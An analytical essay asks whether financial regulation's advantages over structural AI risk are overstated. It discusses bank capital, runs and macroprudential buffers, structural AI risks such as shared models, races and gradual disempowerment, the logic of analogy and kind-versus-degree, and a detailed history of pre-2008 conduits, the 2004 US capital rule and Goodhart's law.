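# Are finance's regulatory advantages over structural AI risk overstated?

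## The comparison between financial regulation and structural AI risk

Financial regulation is the set of laws, inspections and capital rules governments use to try to keep banks and markets from failing in ways that hurt everyone else. Structural AI risk is the harm that can arise from how artificial intelligence changes incentives, institutions and the balance of power, rather than from a single accident or misuse. Writers on AI governance often compare the two and usually conclude that AI risk is harder to oversee. Bank supervisors have legal power to inspect financial firms and enforce rules on them. They can read firms' accounts, study past crises and fall back on a central bank. Overseers of structural AI risk seem to have no comparable resources. Skeptics reply that supervisors before the 2007–08 crisis also missed much of the danger and had little experience to go on, yet governments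 still managed to build tools against system-wide risk.

### Banks, runs and system-wide crises

A bank's balance sheet lists the money the bank has raised on one side and what it has done with that money on the other, and the two totals must be equal. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a 2013 Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, divides the money raised into liabilities, which the bank owes to depositors and other lenders, and capital, which is the bank's own. If a bank lends out £100, using £92 from depositors and £8 from its shareholders, the £8 is its capital. If borrowers then fail to repay £5, the bank has £95 of assets against £92 of debt, so the shareholders bear the loss and the bank carries on with £3 of capital. If borrowers fail to repay £10, the bank has £90 of assets against £92 of debt and is insolvent. These totals leave out some possible sources of loss, such as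 promises to lend later and derivative contracts. Accountants call these off-balance-sheet exposures, and they played a large part in the 2008 financial crisis.

How much capital a bank needs depends on which losses it can predict. Farag and colleagues imagine a bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five of them never to repay. It has to charge just over 5% interest to break even, and with enough past data it can estimate its expected losses fairly well. Capital covers losses above that estimate, for example when a large shock makes many borrowers default together. So even in finance, past data helps least with the losses that bring down whole systems.

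Banks' second weakness is that they take money that depositors can withdraw at any time and lend it out for years. A run happens when many depositors want their money at once and the bank cannot turn its loans into cash fast enough. In *Bank Oversight*, Barr (2023), then the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, described one such run to the US Senate. On Wednesday 8 March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on a sale of securities. On Thursday its depositors, many of them technology companies with ties to the same investors, pulled out more than $40 billion, and on Friday the bank failed.

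Trouble at one bank can spread because depositors elsewhere begin to suspect that their own bank made similar loans or lent money to the one that failed. Systemic risk is the risk that such trouble spreads until the whole financial system stops working. In 2007–08, losses on US subprime mortgages (home loans to borrowers with weak credit) grew into a global crisis in roughly this way. In March 2023 the authorities feared a repeat. Depositors ran on a second bank, Signature, which also failed. The government then guaranteed every deposit at both banks, and the Federal Reserve offered other banks loans of up to a year against safe securities. A central bank acts as lender of last resort when it lends to solvent firms in a panic and nobody else will.

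Microprudential rules aim to keep individual firms safe, and macroprudential tools the financial system as a whole. In *Implementing a macroprudential framework*, the economist Borio (2010) explained that macroprudential regulators decide how safe the system should be and work down from there to what each bank must do. The standard example is the countercyclical capital buffer. When lending is growing much faster than the economy, the regulator might require every bank to find an extra £1 of capital for each £100 of lending, while profits are high and capital is cheap to raise. When loans start to go bad, the regulator drops the requirement so that banks can take the losses without cutting off their borrowers. Borio was also concerned about banks that would fail together because they hold similar loans or owe one another money. The principle there is to require more of an institution the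 more it adds to the risk to the whole system.

### Structural AI risk and its three cases

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) proposed a structural perspective because analysts were sorting AI risks into misuse, such as a criminal faking a video, and accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading the road. Both categories focus on the last step before the harm and on one person or system whose better behavior would have prevented it. Zwetsloot and Dafoe argued that in many situations the level of risk would hardly change if any one agent behaved differently. They compared these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off.

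Their historical example is the European railway network before the First World War. On one reading, which historians still debate, interlocking timetables forced states into fast, all-or-nothing decisions to mobilize, though the trains worked as designed and nobody misused them. Circumstances also shape technology. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to stop, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. The engineers were also under pressure to impress a new chief executive.

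Gradual disempowerment is the structural risk that people slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI takes over the work that gave them that influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that these systems serve people tolerably well today because people steer them openly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and because the systems depend on people. States need taxpayers and soldiers, and firms need workers, who receive about 60% of US national output as pay. If AI does the work, that dependence ends. Open steering also weakens, because people without wages have less to spend and a state that does not need them has less reason to respond to them. Losses in one area then speed losses in others, as when companies that profit from replacing workers use the money to lobby for looser rules. This could happen without any AI system disobeying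 anyone, and Kulveit and colleagues think the result could be effectively irreversible.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, objects that scenarios of this type contain only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out that people who see their position slipping organize and resist, so they describe a society sliding toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The objection is fair, though it shows only that the slide could be interrupted. This matters for the comparison with finance because a society that can push back partway has some chance to learn from its early mistakes.

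"Structural AI risk" is too broad for a single answer on whether banking is a good model for it, so three cases need separate answers.

With shared models, many users rely on the same few AI systems. Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, give the example of a leading language model with a systematic bias, which would cause the same error in hiring, lending and content moderation at once. Separate models can also fail together if their developers trained them on similar data. Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *How central banks can meet the financial stability challenges*, expect most financial institutions to buy their AI from a handful of vendors because so few can afford to build their own. They call the result a risk monoculture, in which pension funds and hedge funds would see danger in the same places and act alike despite their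 quite different aims. Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) also count concentration and model uniformity among the features of AI that could amplify systemic financial risk. This case is the closest to banking because it is nearly the problem of similar loans that worried Borio. Small institutions with the same weakness can be dangerous as a group, and Borio pointed out that the turmoil in US banking during the Great Depression did not start with the largest banks.

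In a race, developers or states cut corners on safety because they expect their rivals to do so. The Uber engineers are a small example. For a larger one, Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote the former US defense official Bob Work, who thought the United States would pursue autonomous weapons only if adversaries did so first and gained an advantage from their machines' speed. Each side may prefer that nobody race but still be worse off if it stops alone. A credit boom is somewhat similar, since a cautious bank loses customers to a careless one.

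Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence, and it is hard to name a financial counterpart. It can happen without any firm failing or anyone panicking. Kulveit and colleagues expect that the economy might look healthy by the usual measures, with fast growth and rapid invention, while people lose their say in what it produces.

### The advantages claimed for finance

Those who think finance has the easier task credit it with five advantages.

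Finance's most familiar regulatory advantage is visibility, meaning how much of a risk an overseer can measure while it is still building up. Supervisors can demand a bank's accounts and check that its assets equal its liabilities plus equity. In *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, Mehta (2026) proposes adapting banking rules to AI but concedes that AI capability has no comparable accounting identity to audit. Finance also has a record of past crises similar enough to one another that regulators can use them to estimate causes, frequency and warning signs.

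Financial regulators can express the safety of a mortgage lender and of a trading house in a common unit, capital per unit of risky assets, and add the figures up. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee can therefore state a benchmark for the whole UK system, around 13% of risk-weighted assets (a total in which riskier loans count for more). Hacker and colleagues write that financial markets, though complex, work within fairly well-defined limits of capital and regulation, which AI ecosystems lack.

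Finance also has central banks, which can limit the damage from an unforeseen failure by lending in an emergency. Each country has financial supervisors with legal powers, and the Basel Committee sets international standards for them to apply. AI has national institutes and some new laws, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought the hardest gap to fill was at the international level, where no authority stands above the competing states.

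*Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, an article in the business school INSEAD's publication INSEAD Knowledge by Nathanial, Zuluaga Martínez and colleagues (2023), argues that finance has several regulatory advantages over AI. Financial firms and regulators can use quantitative models that draw on a wealth of data about earlier crises. For AI, they write, "there is no history to build on, nor data on past crises", so risk meters modelled on finance's might miss important dangers. They add that financial regulators know the types of risk their industry faces, while AI is full of unknown unknowns, and that regulators trail further behind the firms they oversee in AI than in banking. Large banks must also be able to survive 30 days of extreme stress, which gives governments time to coordinate, whereas they think a serious AI emergency would call for a response within a day.

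The article predates much of the present AI industry and covers technology risk in general, including online disinformation. The point about speed applies much better to the sudden failure of a shared model than to a loss of influence that takes decades. Nathanial and colleagues wanted technology firms to copy a good deal from banking, including outside oversight and stress tests, and they thought imperfect rules that improve over time were much better than none. They did not go further and conclude that, because AI lacks finance's advantages, effort on structural AI risk achieves little.

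### The skeptical argument and its opposite

The skeptical argument attacks that further step. Few writers set it out in full, so the version here is a reconstruction:

1. Before 2008, supervisors could not see much of the risk that was building up in the financial system.
2. They had few comparable crises to learn from.
3. Governments and regulators built macroprudential tools anyway.
4. The gaps in what anyone knows and can do about structural AI risk are of the same sort.
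5. So those gaps do not show that structural AI risk is intractable, that is, that added effort would solve little of the problem.

The conclusion is modest. It takes away one reason for pessimism and leaves open how much progress to expect.

Finance research supports the claims that supervisors lack important information and have few past crises to learn from. Danielsson and Uthemann write that the authorities did not have the data that would have revealed the weaknesses behind the 2008 crisis, and that the law kept them from combining much of the data that did exist. They also hold that every crisis differs significantly from earlier ones, partly because supervisors guard against the last one and new trouble starts where they are not looking. Danielsson (2024), in *AI and Systemic Risk*, puts the frequency of crises at one in 43 years. Neither work is about structural AI risk. Danielsson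 and Uthemann use these facts to argue that AI cannot foresee financial crises, while the skeptic uses them to argue that finance's regulatory advantages are overstated.

The published argument closest to the whole comparison is in *Lenny Mendonca & Martin Neil Baily see looming worker displacement* (Mendonca and Baily, 2026). They recall how opaque banking was before 2008 and treat the reforms that followed as a roadmap for systemic risks in the AI industry. They are confident about concentration and correlated failure, which roughly correspond to the case of shared models, but regard worker displacement, which is closer to the loss of influence, as the deeper challenge.

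The opposing argument deserves the same treatment:

1. Macroprudential tools act on things that existed before the tools did: capital, debts, and the state's legal power over banks.
2. What supervisors lacked before 2008 was mostly information about those things, and governments could order banks to supply it.
3. Regulators built the tools after a crisis that the financial system survived, with central banks' help, so they had a fresh failure to study.
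4. Structural AI risk may offer no agreed quantity to regulate, no rescuer, and in the worst case no failure that people could survive and learn from.
5. So the success of financial reform is weak evidence that similar effort on structural AI risk would succeed.

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to this side. They say that for many social systems we lack outside reference points for measuring how well they serve people, that disempowerment may disable the usual means of correcting course, and that "no one has a concrete plausible plan" for stopping it. However, they believe that intervention is still possible. Mehta belongs partly to each camp, calling today's AI governance problem "structurally analogous" to that of banking before 2008 but also listing where the analogy fails, including AI's lack of a lender of last resort.

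A defender of finance's advantages can grant that supervisors in 2006 had poor visibility and few past crises to study. But the skeptic addresses finance's other advantages (the common unit, the rescuer and the existing institutions) only through step 4, the claim that the gaps are of the same sort. That claim needs a test for whether more data, money, time or legal power would close a given gap. It also needs checking case by case, since it could well hold for shared models and fail for the loss of human influence.

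## What makes a difference one of kind rather than degree

In *Intellect*, a reprinted chapter on whether the human mind is unique, the philosopher Mortimer Adler (2020) holds that two things differ in kind if one has at least one property that the other lacks. In his examples, a triangle and a circle differ in kind because only the triangle has angles, while two airport runways of different lengths differ in degree. Finance and AI differ in kind in many ways by this standard, but so do any two industries, so the standard doesn't help a regulator.

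This comparison needs a narrower definition of degree and kind, based on what a regulatory tool is for. A gap between finance and AI is a difference in degree if more data, money, time or legal power would close it without changing the tool's function. It is a difference in kind if no added resources would close it, because something the tool needs to work does not exist.

### Three tests for a gap

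That definition contains two tests, and past experience adds a third. The closure test is whether more data, money, time or authority would close the gap. The function test is whether the tool could work at all without what is missing. The precedent test is whether anyone has ever closed a similar gap.

A town that must design a flood wall from a short river record faces a gap of degree on all three tests. Suppose the wall must hold back the hundred-year flood, which has a 1% chance of happening in any given year, and the town has measured its river for only ten years. The chance that the record contains even one such flood is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, so the engineers are probably extrapolating from smaller floods. More resources would help, because each further year of readings improves the estimate, and in the meantime the engineers can use records from similar rivers or look for old high-water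 marks. The wall also works without a good estimate. If the engineers guess too high, the town wastes money, and if they guess too low, the river overflows the wall more often than planned, but either way the wall holds back some water. The problem also has precedent, since every river with a long record once had a short one.

Now suppose the council passes a rule that the town's "risk" must stay below a fixed limit, but nobody has said whether to measure the height of the water, the cost of damaged houses, the number of deaths or the chance that families move away for good. Hiring ten surveyors would not help, because they would not know what to measure. As the political scientist Giovanni Sartori wrote in *Concept Misformation in Comparative Politics* (1970), "We cannot measure unless we know first what it is that we are measuring." The limit also fails the function test, since nobody could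 tell whether the town had broken it.

The council's authority complicates this example, because it could end the confusion by ruling that "risk" means the expected yearly cost of flood damage. If people were worried about that cost all along, the gap was only one of degree. But if they feared that the town would slowly empty, the official number could stay low while residents kept leaving. An official definition closes the gap only if the measure tracks the harm people fear. The undefined risk is therefore different in kind only if no measure would track that harm, not merely because the council hasn't chosen one.

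The precedent test is better at showing that a gap can close than that it can't. People spoke of hot and cold long before anyone had a thermometer, so at least one vague idea has become a measurable quantity. If the cases are alike, one such success refutes the claim that these gaps never close. A lack of successes is much weaker evidence for that claim, because it may only mean that nobody has tried.

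A difference is one of kind only if it fails both the closure test and the function test. The river's unrecorded levels from 1700 can't be recovered, so that gap fails the closure test, but it passes the function test because the engineers can build the flood wall without them. Each tool also has to be judged separately. A council that cannot enforce a limit on an undefined risk can still run evacuation drills.

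### Judging an argument from analogy

"Regulators managed it in finance, so they could manage it for AI" is an argument from analogy. It infers that because a less familiar case resembles a familiar one in some ways, it also does in another. Counting the similarities and subtracting the differences is a poor way to judge such an argument, as an example in *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), Paul Bartha's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, shows. "Has the same color as", said of swans, obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as", said of lines. Swans of one color often gather in groups, yet nobody would infer that lines of one length do.

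Counting similarities has other problems. Pietsch points out in *A causal approach to analogy* that there is no common unit for weighing a shared color against a difference in size. Some similarities also weaken an argument from analogy. Microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but cold hinders life, so the analogy supports life on Mars today less strongly than life on early Mars.

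Mary Hesse's *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966) offered a better method, which Bartha (2015) describes in *Analogy in the natural sciences*. Hesse compared the two cases in a table. For the question of whether there might be people on the moon, one column lists what is true of the Earth (it is round, it has an atmosphere, it has people) and the other lists what is true of the moon. The rows show the similarities and differences, and the columns show the causal connections within each case, which determine which similarities and differences matter. Both bodies are round, but roundness does nothing to keep people alive. The moon's lack of an atmosphere rules out people there because they need air.

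Hesse set three conditions for a good analogy. The two cases must have observable similarities, those similarities must be causally linked to the predicted feature, and the new case must not be known to lack anything essential to the old one. For example, physicists had modelled heat on the flow of a fluid. Hesse considered that analogy unacceptable once they discovered that heat is not conserved, because conservation was central to the theory of fluids.

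Bartha thinks these requirements are on the right track but too strict. Benjamin Franklin rightly predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning because lightning shared twelve properties with electricity in the laboratory, though he knew of no cause connecting those properties to the prediction. It is also impossible to say which differences are essential without knowing what the analogy is supposed to prove. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2009), Bartha instead requires the argument to state a clear relationship in the familiar case that could also hold in the new one. There must also be no "critical disanalogy", a known difference that would break that relationship.

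In geometry, for example, the square has the largest area of all rectangles with a given perimeter, which suggests that the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Rectangles and boxes differ in many ways, but the only differences that matter here are those that affect the reason the square has the largest area. One reason is that a rectangle's length and width have a fixed sum, and two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. The same is true of three numbers. The areas of a box's three different faces have a fixed sum, and their product is the square of the volume, so the volume is largest when those areas are equal, which makes the box a cube.

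The relationship that matters for a regulatory tool is whatever made it work in finance. Bank capital works because shareholders take losses before depositors do. This holds whether the firm sells mortgages or software, but it would fail if the loss were one that money cannot absorb, such as the loss of people's influence over their government. The function test is Bartha's "no critical disanalogy" condition applied to a rule.

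The same standard applies to the skeptical argument, which also reasons from finance to AI. The skeptic has to show that supervisors before 2008 saw little and that regulators built tools anyway, explain how they managed it, and show that the explanation could hold for structural AI risk. If they managed it because governments could order banks to supply the missing figures, as the opposing argument holds, then such figures are critical, and no number of other similarities would make up for their absence.

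Even a sound analogy may establish only that an idea deserves investigation. Pietsch separates analogies that support predictions from analogies that supply concepts. Researchers who test a drug on mice to predict its effects on people need the same causes to be at work in both. James Clerk Maxwell borrowed the mathematics of heat to think about electricity, and that analogy only had to prove fruitful. People use finance both ways. The claim that buffers would make AI safer is a prediction and needs a causal case, whereas the concept of systemic risk only has to be useful for thinking about AI.

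Pietsch also describes how a prediction can still hold when a cause is missing, because another cause can produce the same effect. For example, both gravity and an electromagnetic field can make an object accelerate. Similarly, AI's lack of a central bank is critical only if nothing else could do the part of the central bank's job that matters.

### How analogies have steered technology rules

Policymakers rarely apply tests like these before they adopt an analogy. The Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, a 2023 literature review by Matthijs Maas, collects 55 analogies for AI and describes how they affect which problems regulators take up, which remedies look natural and how courts read the law. The 55 include AI as a driver of shifting incentives but not AI as a banking system. In a clear example from before the current AI debate, the US military for more than a decade described the internet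 as "cyberspace", another domain of war alongside land, sea, air and space. That framing expanded the military's part in cybersecurity and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

Maas's account of whether developers should publish AI systems that people could misuse contains a clear example of a critical disanalogy. Some people compared publishing such systems to disclosing software flaws, which has traditionally favored defenders, largely because engineers can patch the software. If an AI system exploits a weakness in how people or institutions behave, a patch may be far more expensive or impossible. The two cases have much in common, but this difference is critical because it may remove the main reason disclosure works for software.

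The review also covers cases in which lawmakers settled on a definition that officials could check but that later no longer quite matched the lawmakers' goal, much as the council's ruling on "risk" might. US export controls in the 1990s set thresholds for "high-performance computers" as though the technology would not improve. The Outer Space Treaty restricted nuclear weapons in orbit, and the Soviet Union then developed a system that could put them in space without technically putting them in orbit.

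Framing has a limited effect, though. In a 2011 experiment that Maas cites, people who read about crime as a "virus" gave more weight to measures like those used in public health than people who read about it as a "beast," but most people in both groups still favored law-and-order responses. Maas concludes that a metaphor cannot be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is reasonable for metaphors that direct attention, but a metaphor used to argue that a rule will work can fail in the way Hesse and Bartha describe.

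### Objections to the distinction

Some philosophers and social scientists would say that the line between kind and degree is too vague to rely on this heavily, since a risk can be half defined and a measure can capture part of a harm. In *Comparing and Miscomparing*, Sartori (1991) called the uncritical habit of turning every difference in kind into one of degree "degreeism". Sartori complained that researchers who treat all countries as more or less democratic can move the cut-off points until the awkward exceptions to their theory disappear. A skeptic who calls every gap "only a matter of degree" risks the same mistake. Two things must share an attribute before one can have more of it, so the skeptic needs to identify that attribute.

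Some cases are still borderline. When a survey captures only part of a harm, the tests may be inconclusive, and it is better to ask how much the survey misses than to force the case into one category. But a river with ten years of readings still differs in kind from a "risk" with nothing to measure.

Another worry is that a large enough difference in degree behaves like a difference in kind. Adler's example is water. Ice, liquid and steam seem to be three kinds of thing, though they differ only in how their molecules move. Adler called such differences in kind "superficial" and admitted he could not confidently name a deeper one in the physical world. In practice, the worry is about time. A town that has to build this year cannot wait a century for flood readings, and even a full century of them would have only a 63% chance of including a hundred-year flood.

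The worry is justified as far as deadlines go, and the closure test should include one: would the added resources close the gap before anyone needs the tool? A gap that fails on time may still pass the function test, as the river does, because engineers can build the wall higher to allow for what they do not know. Partial effort also pays off differently. Twenty years of readings are better than ten, while twenty surveyors of an undefined risk are no better than ten. That is a real difference even if, somewhere underneath, everything is a matter of degree. (It does not by itself settle how much progress extra effort would buy.)

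The hardest objection to answer is that either side can get the verdict it wants by choosing how broadly to describe a tool's function. If a bank capital rule's function is "to reduce harm", something in AI can surely perform it, and every gap becomes one of degree. But nothing in AI can perform the function "to make banks fund 13% of their risk-weighted assets with capital", and under that description every gap becomes one of kind. Sartori saw the same problem in political science, where scholars stretched terms such as "ideology" so far that they applied to everything and no longer explained anything.

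The best reply is to describe a tool's function by the mechanism that makes it work, so that both sides argue from the same description. For the countercyclical buffer, that mechanism is a loss-absorbing reserve that banks build in good times and draw on in bad ones. "Reducing harm" is too broad because it omits the mechanism. Requiring the reserve to be shareholders' money is too narrow if something else could absorb losses in the same way. An AI version would need a way to tell good times from bad, a reserve that can absorb the harm in question, and someone with the power to make developers build it.

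They may still disagree about why a tool worked in finance. Some might credit the buffer's reserve, and others the warning that banks receive when a regulator raises the requirement. A warning needs no reserve, so the choice of explanation could change the verdict for AI. Evidence from banking can help decide between these explanations, but it can't settle an argument over the word "function".

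## What bank supervisors could see before 2008

The skeptical argument starts from the claim that supervisors before 2008 could not see much of the risk building up in the financial system, which is truer of some risks than others. No official statistic recorded how risky new American mortgages were. But the guarantees through which mortgage losses reached some of the world's largest banks appeared in ratings reports and company filings, and US regulators had written a rule about them. Better data would have helped with the mortgages but done little about the guarantees, a danger that regulators knew of and allowed.

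### Conduits and the guarantees behind them

Banks took on much of this risk through conduits, companies they set up to hold financial assets off their own balance sheets. Acharya, Schnabl and Suarez (2013), in *Securitization without risk transfer*, reconstructed how they worked. Suppose a conduit buys $100 million of four-year mortgage-backed securities, which are bonds that pay investors out of many homeowners' monthly payments. It pays for them by selling asset-backed commercial paper, a kind of IOU due within about 30 days. The buyers are mostly money market funds, which want a safe place for cash. Every month or so the conduit sells new paper to repay the old. The bonds earn more interest than the paper costs, and the bank takes the difference as profit or fees.

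This is ordinary banking, and it carries the usual risk of a run. Money market funds accepted that risk because the bank behind the conduit, its sponsor, guaranteed the paper. If house prices fall and the bonds are worth only $90 million, the funds stop buying new paper. The sponsor then has to take over the bonds at the full $100 million and bears the $10 million loss, as if it had owned them all along.

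The wording of the guarantee determined how much capital the bank needed. Under a credit guarantee, the bank had to repay lenders whatever happened to the assets, and regulators required as much capital as for assets on the bank's own books. Under a liquidity guarantee, the bank had to repay lenders only if the assets were not in default. In principle this covered temporary cash shortages, not bad loans, so until 2004 US regulators required no capital for liquidity guarantees of up to a year. Banks took advantage of this by defining default so that it would come late, for instance as a downgrade below investment grade. The typical paper had a maturity of 28 days, so lenders would almost always be repaid before the assets met that definition. In January 2007, liquidity guarantees covered 61% of the paper and credit guarantees 13%.

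Structured investment vehicles (SIVs) were conduits that also sold longer-term debt without a guarantee. They were notorious after the crisis but accounted for only 7% of asset-backed commercial paper.

Outstanding asset-backed commercial paper doubled from $650 billion in January 2004 to $1.3 trillion in July 2007, more than the $940 billion market in US Treasury bills. Citigroup's conduits held about $93 billion, slightly more than its regulatory capital of $91 billion. The Dutch bank ABN Amro had $69 billion in conduits and $31 billion of capital. On 9 August 2007 the French bank BNP Paribas stopped withdrawals from three funds that had invested in mortgage securities. Within a day, the premium that conduits paid to borrow overnight rose from 0.1 to 1.5 percentage points, and by December lenders had withdrawn more than a third of their money.

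Acharya and colleagues found that every one of those lenders with a liquidity guarantee got its money back. Only 2.5% of the paper outstanding in July 2007 had defaulted by the end of 2008. They estimate that the banks lost between $68 billion and $204 billion, assuming loss rates of 5% and 15% on the conduits' assets. Selling loans on as securities was supposed to spread risk away from banks, but in this market it hardly did.

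### What official statistics showed and missed

In *Financial Statistics for the United States and the Crisis*, Eichner, Kohn and Palumbo (2010) examined how much of the build-up to the crisis had shown up in government figures. All three worked at the Federal Reserve, where Kohn was vice chairman, so they were studying a failure their own institution had a part in.

Before 2008, bank supervisors could see the national accounts, which track how much each sector of the economy saves, invests and borrows. In the 1980s and 1990s, US households lent an average of $199 billion a year more than they borrowed (in 2005 dollars). From 2000 to 2007 they borrowed $189 billion a year more than they lent, apparently for the first time in the postwar period. Much of the money came from abroad. These figures were available almost in real time, and they pointed to the right part of the economy.

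Figures on household debt did not show why people were borrowing or whether they could repay. Other standard measures, such as the share of their homes' value that people owned outright, gave no clear warning either. That share grows whenever a house gains value, even if the loan is reckless.

More than 75% of subprime mortgages made from 2003 to 2007 had a low interest rate for the first two or three years and a much higher one afterwards. Borrowers were supposed to refinance before the rate rose, which worked only while house prices kept going up. The median subprime borrower who bought a home between 2005 and mid-2007 borrowed the full price. About 8% of the subprime loans made in 2007 were at least 90 days late within a year. Economists worked all this out from records of individual loans. Eichner and colleagues say the best and possibly only way to have seen lending standards slip in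 time was through data that companies sold to lenders for finding customers. They doubt that such data existed before 2004, or that anyone would have thought it worth studying.

Official statistics also missed much of the short-term borrowing outside ordinary banks. The largest part was in repurchase agreements, or repos, in which a securities dealer sells a bond and promises to buy it back, often the next day, at a slightly higher price. In effect, the dealer borrows money with the bond as collateral. Lenders protect themselves by lending a little less than the bond is worth, a discount called a haircut.

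Dealers reported only net figures for their repos to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. A dealer that had borrowed $100 million and lent $95 million in matching trades could report $5 million. That is a reasonable summary in calm times, but in a panic lenders may refuse to renew any of the $100 million while the dealer struggles to collect the $95 million. Eichner and colleagues cite an estimate by Hördahl and King (2008) that gross repos in the US market came to about $10 trillion at the end of 2007, more than seven times the net figure in the official accounts and twice the size of the market five years earlier. Gross totals can count the same cash more than once as it passes from dealer to dealer, so $10 trillion probably overstates the amount that could have vanished, but the net figure was still a poor guide to how much borrowing dealers had to renew.

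The accounts also did not show what the collateral was. Government bonds and similarly safe securities had once backed nearly all of this kind of borrowing, but by 2007 they backed only about a third of it, by some estimates.

Part of the failure was in interpretation. Eichner and colleagues say that policymakers and investors noticed the new mortgages and the new ways of funding them, but took comfort in the belief that the risk had spread among many investors. Much of it had stayed with the core banks through arrangements such as conduit guarantees. Regulators knew many of the pieces, but Eichner and colleagues concede that they generally did not see how the pieces fitted together. The term "shadow banking system" dates from after the crisis had begun.

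### The 2004 rule on conduits

Supervisors had less excuse for not knowing about the conduits, because accounting standard-setters had nearly ended the conduits' advantages a few years earlier. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, it was found to have hidden debts in similar vehicles. The Financial Accounting Standards Board responded in 2003 with a rule that required many sponsors to put their conduits on their own balance sheets. Under the capital rules of the time, banks would then have had to hold capital against all of those assets.

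In July 2004 the four US banking agencies issued a joint rule that let banks that sponsored conduits permanently leave the conduits' assets out of the total that determined their required capital. In the rule, published by the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency as *Risk-Based Capital Guidelines; Capital Adequacy Guidelines; Capital Maintenance* (2004), the agencies argued that sponsors "generally face limited risk exposure", mostly through the guarantees they provided.

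The agencies began to charge capital for short-term liquidity guarantees, at a tenth of the full rate. At the usual 8% minimum, a bank with $100 of ordinary corporate loans on its books needed $8 of capital. A liquidity guarantee on the same loans had required nothing and now required 80 cents. The agencies had first proposed twice as much. Commenters in seven of the 13 letters said that was too high, citing low past losses, and one warned that US banks would lose ground to foreign ones. The agencies mostly agreed, adding that, in their examiners' recent experience, 80 cents was closer to what banks themselves set aside for this risk.

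The agencies also warned that a conduit might call on its guarantee "at the first sign of deterioration" in its assets, which would leave the bank holding assets that were going bad. That is close to what happened three years later. The regulators understood the mechanism but set the capital charge too low, because they based it partly on what the industry told them and partly on losses recorded in good years. The Basel Committee had made a similar choice in 2000, when it turned down countercyclical capital rules.

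Acharya and colleagues treat the rule as a cause of the boom that followed. Commercial paper with liquidity guarantees grew from $500 billion in September 2004 to $900 billion in July 2007. The timing proves little by itself because mortgage lending was booming in the same years, but two other findings are stronger evidence. Spain and Portugal required the same capital for conduit assets as for assets on the books, and their banks sponsored no conduits. Among 126 large American and European banks, those with thinner capital made more use of liquidity guarantees, which saved capital. They did not make more use of credit guarantees, which gave lenders nearly the same protection but saved no capital.

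The regulators did not see everything about conduits either. Eichner and colleagues point out that conduits were moving from traditional assets, such as unpaid customer invoices, into complex mortgage securities, and that the aggregate statistics did not show the shift. Low past losses on invoices are weak evidence about losses on mortgages. Regulators could still have found out what the conduits held, because Moody's, the ratings agency, published reports on nearly every conduit, listing its sponsor, assets and type of guarantee. Acharya and colleagues later built their data from those reports. In a 2003 guide, Moody's even explained that conduits let banks finance their customers without holding extra capital.

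The agencies refused the industry's request to exclude conduits on a bank's balance sheet from the leverage ratio. This ratio is a simpler test that compares a bank's capital with its total assets. Banks got around the refusal by selling outside investors a small note that absorbed a conduit's expected losses, which was enough under the accounting rules to take the conduit off the balance sheet again. By one estimate, these notes equaled 0.1% of conduit assets. Citibank reported in a public filing that it had restructured two conduits with $93 billion of paper this way and had less than $1 billion of conduit assets left on its balance sheet.

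### Why risk moved away from the things supervisors measured

Eichner and colleagues think that collecting whatever data was missing last time can backfire, because firms manage the figures that others judge them by. Economists call this Goodhart's law, which holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once somebody uses it for control.

The first example is Drexel Burnham Lambert, a securities firm that failed in 1990. Drexel depended on short-term loans without collateral, and its lenders withdrew when they lost confidence. In response, regulators tracked unsecured short-term borrowing, and securities firms reduced it and advertised the change. In its 2006 annual report, Bear Stearns, a large investment bank, stressed its extensive use of secured funding, meaning loans with collateral, such as repos.

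Repos looked safe because their collateral in 1990 was almost entirely US government and agency bonds, which tend to gain value in a panic as investors rush to safety. By 2007 much of it was mortgage securities, which lost value in that year's panic. Dealers had also wrongly assumed that a lender with good collateral would not worry about the borrower. Money market funds worried about both and paid attention to rumors. Bear Stearns had been doing well by the measure that mattered after Drexel, but in March 2008 its repo lenders pulled back, and JPMorgan Chase bought it that month.

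The other example is tranches, the slices into which banks divide a pool of mortgages. Investors in the top tranche have first claim on the homeowners' payments, and those in the bottom tranche take the first losses. In 1987 a trader at Merrill Lynch lost $377 million on tranches with heavy exposure to interest rates, and several firms suffered similar losses in the early 1990s. From then on, ratings agencies, stock analysts and the banks' own risk managers watched whether a bank had sold its riskiest tranches, so banks made sure to sell them by paying buyers generously.

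A pool of mortgages brings in a limited amount of money. If $100 million of mortgages yields $6 million a year and the buyers of the riskiest $5 million want $1 million of it, everyone else has to share $5 million, a return of about 5.3%. The middle tranches became hard to sell because they were clearly riskier than the top ones and paid less than the bottom ones. Some banks therefore combined their unsold middle tranches into a new pool and divided that into tranches. The new pool had a small, high-paying bottom tranche that sold and a very large top tranche with the highest credit rating and a low return. Few buyers wanted the top tranche, so the banks kept it. Because of its high rating, capital rules required banks to hold little capital against it, and risk managers saw no reason for alarm. Citigroup, Merrill Lynch and UBS ended up with tens of billions of dollars of these securities,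 which concentrated the risk that their controls were supposed to catch.

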